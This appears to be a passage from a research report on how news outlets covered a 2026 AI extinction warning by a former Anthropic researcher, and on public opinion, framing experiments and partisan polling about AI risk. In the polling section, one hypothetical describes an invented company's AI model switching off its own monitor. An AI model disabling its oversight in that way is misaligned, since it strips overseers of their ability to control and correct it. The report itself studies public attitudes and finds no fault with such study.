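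The Next Web, a European technology site, presented the story as a conflict. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) contrasted researchers who supported Coxon with a Pentagon official who didn't. The supporters included Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the Commerce Department's AI standards centre.

### The Fox News column

Fox News also ran a column about the coverage itself, *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026). WFMD, a talk radio station in Maryland, republished it on 14 September, crediting Fox but no individual writer. The writer may have been Howard Kurtz, Fox's media analyst, who had discussed Coxon on his podcast three days earlier, according to Brothers' *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Escalates with Dire Warnings from Tech World* (2026).

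The columnist blames a flood of frightening stories on one post by "a guy no one's ever heard of" and says journalists have little idea how serious the threat is. The second claim is fair to make about reporters who normally cover politics or war. The columnist also asks why Anthropic and OpenAI don't "hit the brakes on their own" if they are so upset. Coxon had already answered that in his post, and Fox Business had reported his answer.

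The table compares this column with five other treatments of the episode.

| Outlet | Leading claim | People quoted | Whose motives are in doubt | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | AI could become smart enough to kill us | Coxon, later Amodei | The companies', in Coxon's accusation | A slowdown (Amodei) |
| Fox Business, news | Over 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone | Hubinger, Coxon | The companies', in Coxon's accusation | A temporary ban on improving models (Coxon) |
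| Fox News, column | One post caused a flood of alarming coverage | Coxon, Trump | The companies' | Companies could stop by themselves; politicians want hearings or a pause |
| Fortune, commentary by Forlini | The warning lacks evidence and a plan | Coxon, Hubinger, two technology journalists | Coxon's, but Forlini mostly clears him | More specific disclosures by insiders |
| The Next Web, news by Constantin | Researchers back the warning and the Pentagon rejects it | Coxon, Hubinger, Marks, Christiano | Coxon's, followed by his denial | None near the top |
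| The Daily Wire, opinion | The warning is an "op" | Coxon, Anthropic staff, Democrats | Coxon's, Anthropic's and the Democrats' | Some controls, but not run by Democrats |

These six examples illustrate differences but can't measure them, because three are news and three are comment, and a different choice of articles could easily make Fox look more alarmed than CBS. To measure them, researchers would need every article that a fixed list of outlets published about Coxon in, say, the first week, with news and opinion coded separately by people who didn't know the source.

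### Whistleblower or newcomer

Outlets could make Coxon seem more or less credible by choosing which true facts to put first. He had spent about three years in AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic, including only about four months at Anthropic. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) called him a "low-level Anthropic employee", and CNN called him "relatively junior". Fox Business and the conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly's website called him a "whistleblower", as in *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026).

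The whistleblower label is questionable. Forlini quotes Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who objected that Coxon had revealed no private information about either company's practices. Coxon's rank matters less because Hubinger and Marks, who were senior to him, publicly confirmed his main claim about what people inside AI companies believe.

A Daily Wire opinion writer complained that national coverage left out how briefly Coxon had worked at Anthropic. But Axios and CNN both emphasized his low standing, and The Wall Street Journal, according to the writer, gave the facts in its tenth paragraph.

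Outlets also drew different conclusions from Coxon's finances. He told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from inflating the company's value. Forlini thought this protected him from the charge of hypocrisy. The Daily Wire's writer replied that nobody knew how much of OpenAI he owned. The question is reasonable because he had spent most of his career there, but accusing OpenAI of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise the value of its shares.

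### Whether Coxon offered a remedy

Forlini complained mainly that Coxon didn't say what anyone should do. She wanted screenshots, emails, names of leaders who should resign, or a proposed law. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that this would lead to terrible policy.

The complaint about evidence is stronger than the one about remedies. Coxon's post did say that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", which Fox Business reported and Forlini left out. Coxon didn't explain who would enforce the ban, when it would end or how it would bind China. Still, readers of Forlini's commentary would have thought that Coxon's only real request was for other researchers to examine their consciences.

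Forlini wasn't hostile to Coxon. She thought his vagueness might even help, because other employees could now speak up without feeling they had to prove everything.

### How officials responded

The Pentagon official in The Next Web's report dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The site's headline attributed this rejection to the Pentagon itself, which makes one official's remark sound like a considered military judgment.

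Members of Congress responded within hours. By one count in The Daily Wire's essay, two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives called for AI regulation in response to Coxon's post. Three of the 22 were Republicans: Senator Ted Cruz and Representatives Anna Paulina Luna and Nathaniel Moran. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, had one of the most detailed plans. He proposed a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation, certification before release, mandatory insurance, and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models.

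The Daily Wire's writer described this as "pretty much the entire Democratic Party" backing Coxon, while the Fox News column said that politicians in both parties were calling for hearings or a pause. Fox's description fits the count better, since the count includes three Republicans and only 17 other members of Congress, out of more than 250 on the Democratic side.

Axios reported that the AI companies were in "full panic" that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the November elections. This is evidence against the theory that the industry staged the episode to win favourable rules, though one company could have staged it and misjudged the effect, alarming the others.

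President Trump was unmoved. Amodei had published an essay calling for a slowdown across the leading companies, and Trump rejected the idea on the weekend of 12–13 September. The reports of his response differed mainly in which of his words they put first:

- Duster (2026), in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, for NPR, led with his complaint that "negative forces" were predicting things that wouldn't happen.
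- Hagstrom (2026), in *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*, for Fox Business, led with his assurance that AI would bring "more good than bad".
- CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* highlighted his claim that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".
- PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026) led with his rejection of greater oversight.

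Fox Business put Trump's reassurance in its headline, while CBS pointed out in its headline whose warnings he was ignoring. The word "despite" in the CBS headline suggests that he should have listened. But Fox Business also included Amodei's call for a slowdown in its story summary, so readers of either outlet could see that the president and the head of a leading AI company disagreed.

### Complaints about the coverage

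Commentators soon criticized other journalists' coverage of the warning. Fox News' *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026) accused the broadcast networks of spreading doom and reported that Trump had called fears of extinction a "hoax". Thorne's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026), on the conservative site PJ Media, described the episode as an orchestrated campaign. Neither complaint fits conservative news coverage very well, since Fox Business, The Daily Wire and The Washington Times had all reported the warning without much scepticism.

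Another Fox columnist made the distraction argument, which is more common on the left. In *Big Tech invented AI doomsday to duck real life problems*, Marcus (2026) argued that talk of extinction drew attention away from social media addiction, biased algorithms and reform of Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Left-wing critics list some of the same harms, though conservatives who complain about biased algorithms often mean bias against conservatives.

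The technology writer Karl Bode, who is outside the conservative media, also criticized the press. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) argued that the industry had persuaded journalists to repeat doomsday claims with almost no basis in reality. He accepts that careless use of AI could kill many people, so he is not dismissing catastrophic risk in general. He says the press told the public that software had reached human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. Fox Business, however, reported nearly the opposite when it quoted Hubinger saying that the risk from present models is low.

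### What had changed since 2023

Fortune (2026) counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety since 2023. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. CNN later reported nearly 1,400 signatories.

Coxon's warning gave journalists more to report than the 2023 statement had. The statement gave no probability or date, while Hubinger gave both. Journalists could also cite real incidents, and PBS connected the resignation to that summer's hacking disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. The articles that Horváthová studied had relied more on nuclear weapons, *Terminator* films and a thought experiment about paperclips.

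The warning also reached a wider audience. Forlini, who covers AI every day, wrote that it was the first to reach her group chat with reporters who cover other subjects. She said one of them asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. Forlini suspects people were more willing to listen because data centres and job losses had already made them uneasy about AI.

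Questions about motive had become routine in the coverage. Coxon's post itself included a denial that he was doing marketing, and reporters then asked about his shares. In 2023, by contrast, The Independent reported a warning signed by the heads of three AI companies without asking what they stood to gain.

Political leaders also reacted differently. In June 2023 The Times reported that the United States would join a British summit on "existential" AI risk, while in September 2026 the American president dismissed the danger. But nearly all the 2023 articles discussed here are British and nearly all the 2026 ones are American, so some of these contrasts may reflect the country rather than the year. Comparing how the Daily Mail and the Guardian each covered both warnings would be a better test of change over time.

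## What coverage does to public attention and opinion

Before 2026, warnings of extinction drew short bursts of public attention but did not put AI among the issues people considered most important. In experiments, a few alarming headlines made people rate the danger of catastrophe slightly higher, but did not consistently make them worry less about present harms. Each experiment tested one brief exposure, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of watching Fox News or reading The Guardian for months.

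### How researchers test agenda-setting

McCombs's test compares how issues rank in news coverage and in public concern. Suppose researchers rank five issues for March, with these invented results:

| Issue | Rank by coverage | Rank by public concern | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Economy | 2 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| AI | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Health care | 4 | 3 | +1 | 1 |
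| Crime | 5 | 4 | +1 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an issue's two ranks and n is the number of issues. It equals +1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here there are five issues and the squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 8)/(5 × 24) = 0.60.

That would be an ordinary result for such a study, but AI is third in coverage and last in concern. Dropping AI and reranking the other four issues would raise the correlation to 0.80. So agenda-setting can work for news in general while failing for AI. With only five issues, random rankings would also give a correlation of at least 0.60 about 18 percent of the time.

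Journalists also cover what the public already worries about, so researchers check whether coverage or public concern changes first. If March coverage correlates with April concern at 0.7, but March concern correlates with April coverage at 0.3, the news probably led. With longer records, researchers often use a Granger test, which checks whether adding past coverage improves a forecast of public concern based on past concern. Even a clear result can mislead, because journalists may learn of a dramatic event a few days before the public hears about it through friends or social media.

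Pollsters rarely ask people to name the most important problem often enough for week-by-week tests, so some researchers count web searches instead. *What We Read, What We Search* (2018) describes two such studies. In one, a Granger test indicated that American news coverage of Ebola drove searches about it. In the other, searches about a rumour that Barack Obama was secretly Muslim correlated most strongly with news about it on the day the news was published. Searches show curiosity about an issue, which is different from thinking it important, since someone can look up Ebola symptoms once and still tell a pollster that the economy matters most.

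### Whether news about AI leads the public

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) tested which groups lead and which follow in discussing AI in the United States. The study compared weekly counts of three kinds of text from 2017 to 2019: 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence.

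| When this group's output rose by one standard deviation | This group's output changed by | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Public: −0.1% | 0.90 |
| New York Times | Congress: +13.1% | 0.02 |
| Public | Congress: +22.4% | 0.003 |
| Public | New York Times: +0.9% | 0.83 |
| Congress | Public: +2.4% | 0.002 |

The Times had no measurable effect on how much the public posted about AI. It may have had some effect on Congress, but that result was only borderline in a second model that allowed for delays of up to two weeks. Schiff warns against reading any of these relationships as proof of causation.

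People who used the hashtag #AI in 2018 were probably more interested in the technology than most Americans. They probably often knew about developments before the Times reported them and felt less need for orientation from a newspaper, so they were unlikely to show an agenda-setting effect. The study also ended three years before ChatGPT, and Schiff tracked frames about innovation, ethics and competition, but none specifically about extinction.

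Swedish research gives another reason to expect little effect from extinction coverage. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Adam Shehata and Jesper Strömbäck, which found that issues came to seem more important to Swedes over time if they received more coverage, but found no such effect for issues low on the media's agenda. AI as a whole is no longer low on that agenda, but extinction was still a minor topic in the articles that Allaham and colleagues counted.

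Bruinsma and colleagues studied who wrote about AI in the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers. Of 318 articles that mentioned AI from 2000 to October 2023, only 74 focused on it. Academics wrote 31 of these, people from companies 15 and politicians 14. When politicians stay quiet, readers have few elite cues to follow. This could matter a lot in Sweden, where, according to earlier research by Sören Holmberg, voters in the 1980s and 1990s tended to adopt their parties' opinions on computers and robots.

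### What people search for after a warning

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about extinction warnings. It examined Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025 and found little strong evidence that prominent warnings had increased public interest in regulating AI.

Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement, but remained very low overall. The international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with a much larger jump in searches for "AI suicide". The press was then reporting the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family blamed a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" had also peaked in April 2023,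 after reports of a Belgian man's death, and in October 2024, after reports of a Florida teenager's.

News coverage can therefore prompt people to look for information about AI harms, but coverage of the extinction warnings had much less of this effect than coverage of the suicides. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more with things they can relate to. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect responses to AI risk. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with their data, since a teenager's suicide is a reminder of death too. The third is more plausible, because a parent can easily imagine losing a child but has no experience of an AI takeover.

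Google scales each graph of search interest to its highest point, so a large spike for one phrase makes the others look flat. The graphs can also miss some interest, because someone alarmed by the 2023 statement might have searched for "Geoffrey Hinton" or "will AI kill us" instead of "AI extinction". Trippenbach and colleagues concede that search patterns are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting political activity.

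Their polling is consistent with the searches. In June 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. People ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But they also cite various polls in which about 60 percent of respondents said they were concerned about losing control of AI. A person can hold both views, just as someone can be concerned about earthquakes without considering them when voting.

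### Which messages people find compelling

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person saw each message 3.3 times on average. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything highly.

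Messages about jobs scored best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk scored worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did best among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth of six.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well in the test, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so the results don't show that catastrophe fails to motivate people. An AI-designed weapon that killed millions would be a catastrophe even if nobody lost control of the AI. Campaigners addressing a conservative audience might do better to warn about such weapons than about rogue machines.

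A message that ranks last may still have an effect, because the method only compares messages with each other. Someone who found all 18 moving would still have to call some of them the least compelling. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy message can lower the theme's average. This happened to the mental health theme, where a first-person line about an AI therapist did very badly while the other two messages came out neutral.

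Trippenbach and Scala, who work for the Seismic Foundation, use the study to argue that campaigners should mobilize people over jobs and children, then use the resulting pressure to win safety testing and audits that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They admit that such a campaign might stall after producing something minor, such as age limits on chatbots.

### Whether 2026 changes that judgment

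Their search data end a year before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The response to his post is good evidence that extinction warnings can reach the general public.

There is also some evidence that awareness is growing. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of the danger, has surveyed Americans since December 2022. It asks them to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years, and counts anyone who names AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk. Because the question doesn't mention AI, people are unlikely to name it just to please the pollster. The group's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reported a share of 24 percent, from a sample of about 300. The group's latest figure is 34 percent. If that sample was the same size, the margin of error on the 10-point rise is about 7 points, so the increase is probably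 real.

But awareness shows little about how likely people think a catastrophe is. A person could name AI third, after nuclear war and an asteroid, and think all three extremely unlikely. The rise in awareness could also have come partly or entirely from the hacking incidents, people's own use of chatbots, or films, rather than from the warnings alone.

Other polling shows that the public is worried about AI, but not that AI has become a priority. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, 36 percent of American voters chose "a big threat" as the phrase closest to their view of AI, 35 percent chose "concerning", and only 8 percent chose "exciting". The poll asked about AI directly, so it doesn't measure agenda-setting, which depends on whether voters bring up AI themselves when asked about the country's problems.

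The 2025 judgment therefore needs revising for short-term attention, but not yet for lasting importance. Searches also peaked in May 2023, then fell. To show that 2026 was different, pollsters would need to find more people naming AI as the most important problem well after news coverage had turned to other subjects. Even then, the hacking incidents might partly explain the increase.

### Whether extinction headlines crowd out present harms

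In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, run in February, May and June 2024. They preregistered the experiments by recording their hypotheses before collecting data. All the participants were American except 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

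Hoes and Gilardi showed participants either five headlines with opening sentences about the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, or no headlines. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing or political slant wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

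The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the ratings. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69, so without the adjustment, three or four would appear significant at the usual 5 percent level even if no headline had any effect.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.01) | Not measured | +0.25 (0.01) |
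| Capability to cause existential risks | 1–10 | Not measured | Not measured | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.01) | Not measured | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | Not measured | Not measured | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | Not measured | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | Not measured | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

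The headlines raised the ratings for existential risk by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms in the table were also increases, though only one of the increases was statistically significant after the adjustment. If distraction were common, the ratings for immediate harms should have fallen.

The exception is the second study, in which people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance and is the paper's best evidence for distraction. The larger third study didn't reproduce it. That study's estimate was +0.11 points, and the unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of roughly 0.29 points either way. The result is therefore compatible with a drop of up to about 0.2 points, but not with one of 0.42.

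Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, including the group that had just read five headlines about catastrophe. A newspaper that published more about extinction would add to a worry that was fairly minor, at least in 2024.

Hoes and Gilardi's evidence is less convincing on attention than on worry. Ratings don't force people to choose, so someone can give both dangers a 9, but front pages, parliamentary timetables and research budgets have limited room. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulation. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

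### "Social progress" and "Pandora's box"

Earlier experiments compared hopeful and fearful descriptions of AI. For *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev (2018) first coded 64 stories from three newspapers and CNN. The social progress frame, in which AI improves people's lives, appeared in 43 of them. The Pandora's box frame, in which a technology escapes control and does damage, appeared in 21. A story could contain both frames.

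Obozintsev then edited a New York Times article about software that recognizes emotions into four versions, with one frame, the other, both or neither. Each of 176 students read one version and answered questions about AI.

Only one effect was statistically significant. Students who read both frames felt more hopeful and enthusiastic than the frames' separate effects would predict. Obozintsev suggests that admitting the dangers made the benefits more believable. This is possible, but the thesis reports roughly three dozen statistical tests. Even if the frames had no effect on anything, one or two of them would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance.

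The frightening version was also rather mild. Its warnings were that insurers might raise fees for customers who seemed depressed and that employers might detect bored staff. Neither involves people losing control of a machine, so the experiment can't show how readers respond to stories about extinction.

Asked what came to mind when they heard about AI, most of the students mentioned a threat to humanity, whichever version of the article they had read. Answers included "Robot apocalypse" and "Skynet / The Terminator movies". The article may have added so little because science fiction had already given them the idea of catastrophe.

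A national follow-up, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), did mention extinction. It surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some read that AI could "solve many of the world's problems", some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both and some neither. All then answered three questions about developing, funding and banning AI, which the researchers combined into a score from 0 (most opposed) to 4 (most supportive).

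| Text | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both frames | 2.55 |
| Neither frame | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

The only significant difference was between people who read just the hopeful sentence and people who read just the fearful one. It was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen person from the hopeful group would be more supportive than one from the fearful group about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the sentences had no effect.

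Pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they strengthened the effect of the text when they matched it. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the hopeful sentence with images of Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among people who saw the fearful one with images from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. Illustrating a story about AI safety with a metal skull may therefore influence readers slightly more than the text would alone.

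### What happens when a party takes a side

None of these experiments told people where their party stood. This matters for AI coverage because partisan outlets report the positions of presidents and senators alongside the risks.

Apparently nobody has published an experiment on how party cues affect opinion about extinction risk from AI, though one would be simple to run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers ask Americans whether the government should halt the most advanced AI models, and 55 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans say yes. The researchers tell another randomly chosen group that Democratic leaders support a halt and Republican leaders oppose it, and 65 percent of Democrats and 35 percent of Republicans in that group say yes. The cue would then account for a 25-point increase in the partisan gap, from 5 points to 30.

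In the nearest published experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), Americans read about deceptive uses of AI by either Democratic or Republican candidates. The researchers tested whether people discount bad news about AI when their own side is responsible. They also asked participants whether regulation should favour safety or innovation, and whether to pause the development of powerful AI immediately. In one group of 1,477 people, who on average liked Republicans much more than Democrats, 41 percent supported a pause. Partisans might excuse a deceptive advert by their own candidate without changing their minds about AI, so the design tests loyalty more than whether people copy their leaders' positions.

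Two studies of state legislators suggest that party once mattered little to how politicians responded to arguments about AI. LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) summarizes an experiment in which arguments about ethical harm engaged legislators as much as arguments about economic competitiveness, regardless of party. *How new issues become polarized* found broad bipartisan support for AI policy in its early years, partly because partisan cues were not yet established. By late 2026, the president was dismissing fears of extinction, and those demanding regulation were mostly Democrats. Legislators then had much clearer cues, so repeating the experiment might give a different result.

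The Institute for Family Studies asked voters to judge quotations about AI from prominent people, deliberately leaving out the speakers' names. This is a good way to find out which arguments appeal to voters, but news stories usually name the people they quote. Showing the same quotations with names to a second group would reveal how much of the response depends on the speaker.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered trial, was designed to have some participants think about their economic identity before dividing $100 among four organizations that deal with different consequences of AI. Its listed policy outcomes concern inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination, so it may help explain partisan disagreement over jobs or bias but won't test cues about extinction. The trial was due to run from August to November 2026, when many participants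 could have heard about Coxon's resignation.

### One exposure and months of news

Experiments with headlines usually measure opinion within minutes, so they can't show how quickly the effect fades. How much it would add up over months depends on that rate. Suppose someone sees a similar warning every week, each warning adds *e* points to their concern, and a fraction *r* of the effect remains from one week to the next. The total then approaches e/(1 − r). Hoes and Gilardi found an effect of 0.28 points in their first study. If a tenth of that effect survives each week, the total levels off at 0.31. If half survives, it reaches 0.56. If nine tenths survives, the formula gives 2.8 points, which is implausible on a five-point scale, so repeated warnings would have to lose force at some point.

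Longer exposure can coincide with much bigger changes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard book event with a talk and a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe, if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 percent. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change more. But these people had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk, and their estimates were already high. Without a comparison group, the survey also cannot show how many gave a higher number because they thought it was expected.

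People also choose their news, so the average effect in an experiment could be too high or too low for a newspaper's actual readers. That average can include people who would never have clicked on the extinction headline they were shown. Outside experiments, the people who read most about AI catastrophe may be those who already fear it, while others see only a column calling it a hoax.

Those readers often see the rebuttal along with the warning. Fox Business viewers could hear Evan Hubinger's 10 percent estimate one week and Trump's dismissal of it the next. Bingaman and colleagues' two-frame condition roughly imitates this, and participants in it supported AI about as much as people who read no frame. But both framing sentences began with "Some say", whereas a partisan outlet tells its audience which side to believe, and may do so every day.

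By 2024, people in control groups who saw no headlines during an experiment had probably already heard about AI and extinction many times, as Obozintsev's students had from films six years earlier. Comparing them with people who read five more headlines shows the effect of the extra headlines but misses any effect of earlier coverage.

To measure that accumulated effect, researchers would need to interview the same people repeatedly and record what they watched, or pay a random half of a network's regular viewers to switch to another channel for several months. The second design would provide stronger evidence of cause. However, it would be expensive, and participants could still see the most striking clips from their old channel on their phones.

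## Whether liberals and conservatives are dividing over AI risk

In 2023 American liberals and conservatives were about equally worried that AI would end humanity. By autumn 2026 liberals were considerably more worried, because their concern had risen and conservatives' had not. Most people in both parties still wanted AI to put safety ahead of innovation, but Donald Trump's voters were especially eager to keep America's lead over China.

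### How the gap on extinction opened

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the shares of liberals and conservatives who were concerned that AI would end humanity.

| | 2023 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% | +19 points |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% | −1 point |
| Gap (liberals minus conservatives) | −3 points | +17 points | +20 points |

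Conservatives led by 3 points in 2023 and liberals led by 17 in 2026, a swing of 20 points, 19 of which came from changes among liberals. If each group had about 300 people, which is typical of a poll of 1,000, the margin of error would be about 8 points on the gap in either year and about 11 points on the swing. The conservative lead in 2023 could therefore easily have been chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the liberal lead in 2026 or the swing.

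Ideology was still a poor guide to any one person's answer. Among equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, guessing that everyone was concerned would be right 52.5 percent of the time, while guessing that only the liberals were concerned would be right 58.5 percent of the time. This closer link between opinion and group identity is what DiMaggio and colleagues call consolidation, but the public is far from splitting into two opposed camps.

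The level of concern in 2023 was fairly robust to changes in the survey. That April, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. Because an earlier question in the poll had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have alarmed people, YouGov asked another 1,000 people without that warning. It also listed eight other possible causes of extinction and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. Again, 46 percent were concerned. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

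Part of the gap between Democrats and Republicans existed before Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026. In a YouGov survey of 2,177 American citizens between 18 February and 1 March, 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans said they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In October, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported a poll with a stricter question, in which 40 percent of Democrats, 34 percent of independents and 24 percent of Republicans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI.

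Polls like these can't show whether news coverage caused the change. Pollsters also interview different people each time, so part of the liberal increase could come from a change in who calls themselves liberal. Age alone doesn't explain why liberals are now more concerned than conservatives. Young Americans tend to lean left, and in April 2023 adults under 30 were twice as likely as those 65 and older to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60 against 30 percent), but liberals were no more concerned than conservatives that year.

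### Why polls in 2025 found agreement

Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports on a June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults. In the survey, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats said AI's growing use in daily life made them more concerned than excited. These figures look like good evidence that AI was not dividing the parties.

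Republicans and Democrats were about equally concerned about AI in Pew's 2025 poll, but their views had been moving in opposite directions. In 2023, 59 percent of Republicans and 46 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited. Over the next two years, the Republican share fell by 9 points and the Democratic share rose by 5, turning a 13-point Republican lead into a 1-point Democratic one. Pew asked about AI in daily life and YouGov about extinction, and the partisan gaps they found in 2023 were quite different. In both sets of polls, though, the left has since become more concerned relative to the right, by 14 points in Pew's and 20 in YouGov's.

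The parties seem to have kept moving apart after Pew's survey. In a Harris poll that Axios (2026) reported in May, 44 percent of Republicans but only 35 percent of Democrats had become more positive about AI in the past year. Axios suggested that Trump's embrace of AI might be reassuring Republicans.

An October 2025 survey of 403 Americans by Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and reasoning, also appeared to find agreement. Participants rated their concern about 16 issues from 0 to 4. Travis M. reports in *What concerns people about AI?* that being conservative or progressive did not predict a person's average concern. Conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality (r = −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (r = −0.16), but the study found no such link for superintelligence. Travis M. concluded that concern about AI had not yet been politicized.

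Clearer Thinking's study could easily have missed a divide over superintelligence, because it set aside any correlation weaker than 0.15. If people are split evenly among liberals, moderates and conservatives, and 61, 52.5 and 44 percent of those groups, respectively, are concerned, the correlation between ideology and concern is only about 0.14. A gap as wide as the one YouGov found in 2026 could therefore have existed in the study's sample and still have counted as negligible.

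Larger studies from the same period reached similar conclusions. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and judged that AI "is not a polarized issue", although Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues also wrote in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (March 2026) that AI had not become strongly polarizing in advanced democracies. Their experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy indicated that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people, which would give politicians who knew this a reason to avoid the subject.

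### Five questions about AI

Polls about AI risk ask at least five different questions:

- Extinction: could AI kill everyone?
- General worry: is AI bad for people or society?
- Pace: is AI developing too fast?
- Rules: should companies have to meet safety standards?
- China: should America slow down even if it might fall behind?

A person's answer to one question about AI risk doesn't determine their answers to the others. Consider a Republican who reads about Halden AI, the invented company whose model switched off its own monitor. She might fear extinction, think AI is moving too fast and support compulsory testing, but oppose any delay that let a Chinese company get ahead. Recording only whether she is worried about AI would miss her disagreement with a Democrat over delay.

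Polls from September and October 2026 show how much the party gap depends on the question. They include the ABC News poll, a poll for The Economist described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters.

| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (Democrats minus Republicans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
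| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | ABC News | 66% | 36% | +30 points |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov | 53% | 29% | +24 points |
| High risk of human extinction | ABC News | 40% | 24% | +16 points |
| AI is bad for society | ABC News | 63% | 47% | +16 points |
| High risk that people can't make decisions without AI | ABC News | 68% | 55% | +13 points |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% | +7 points |

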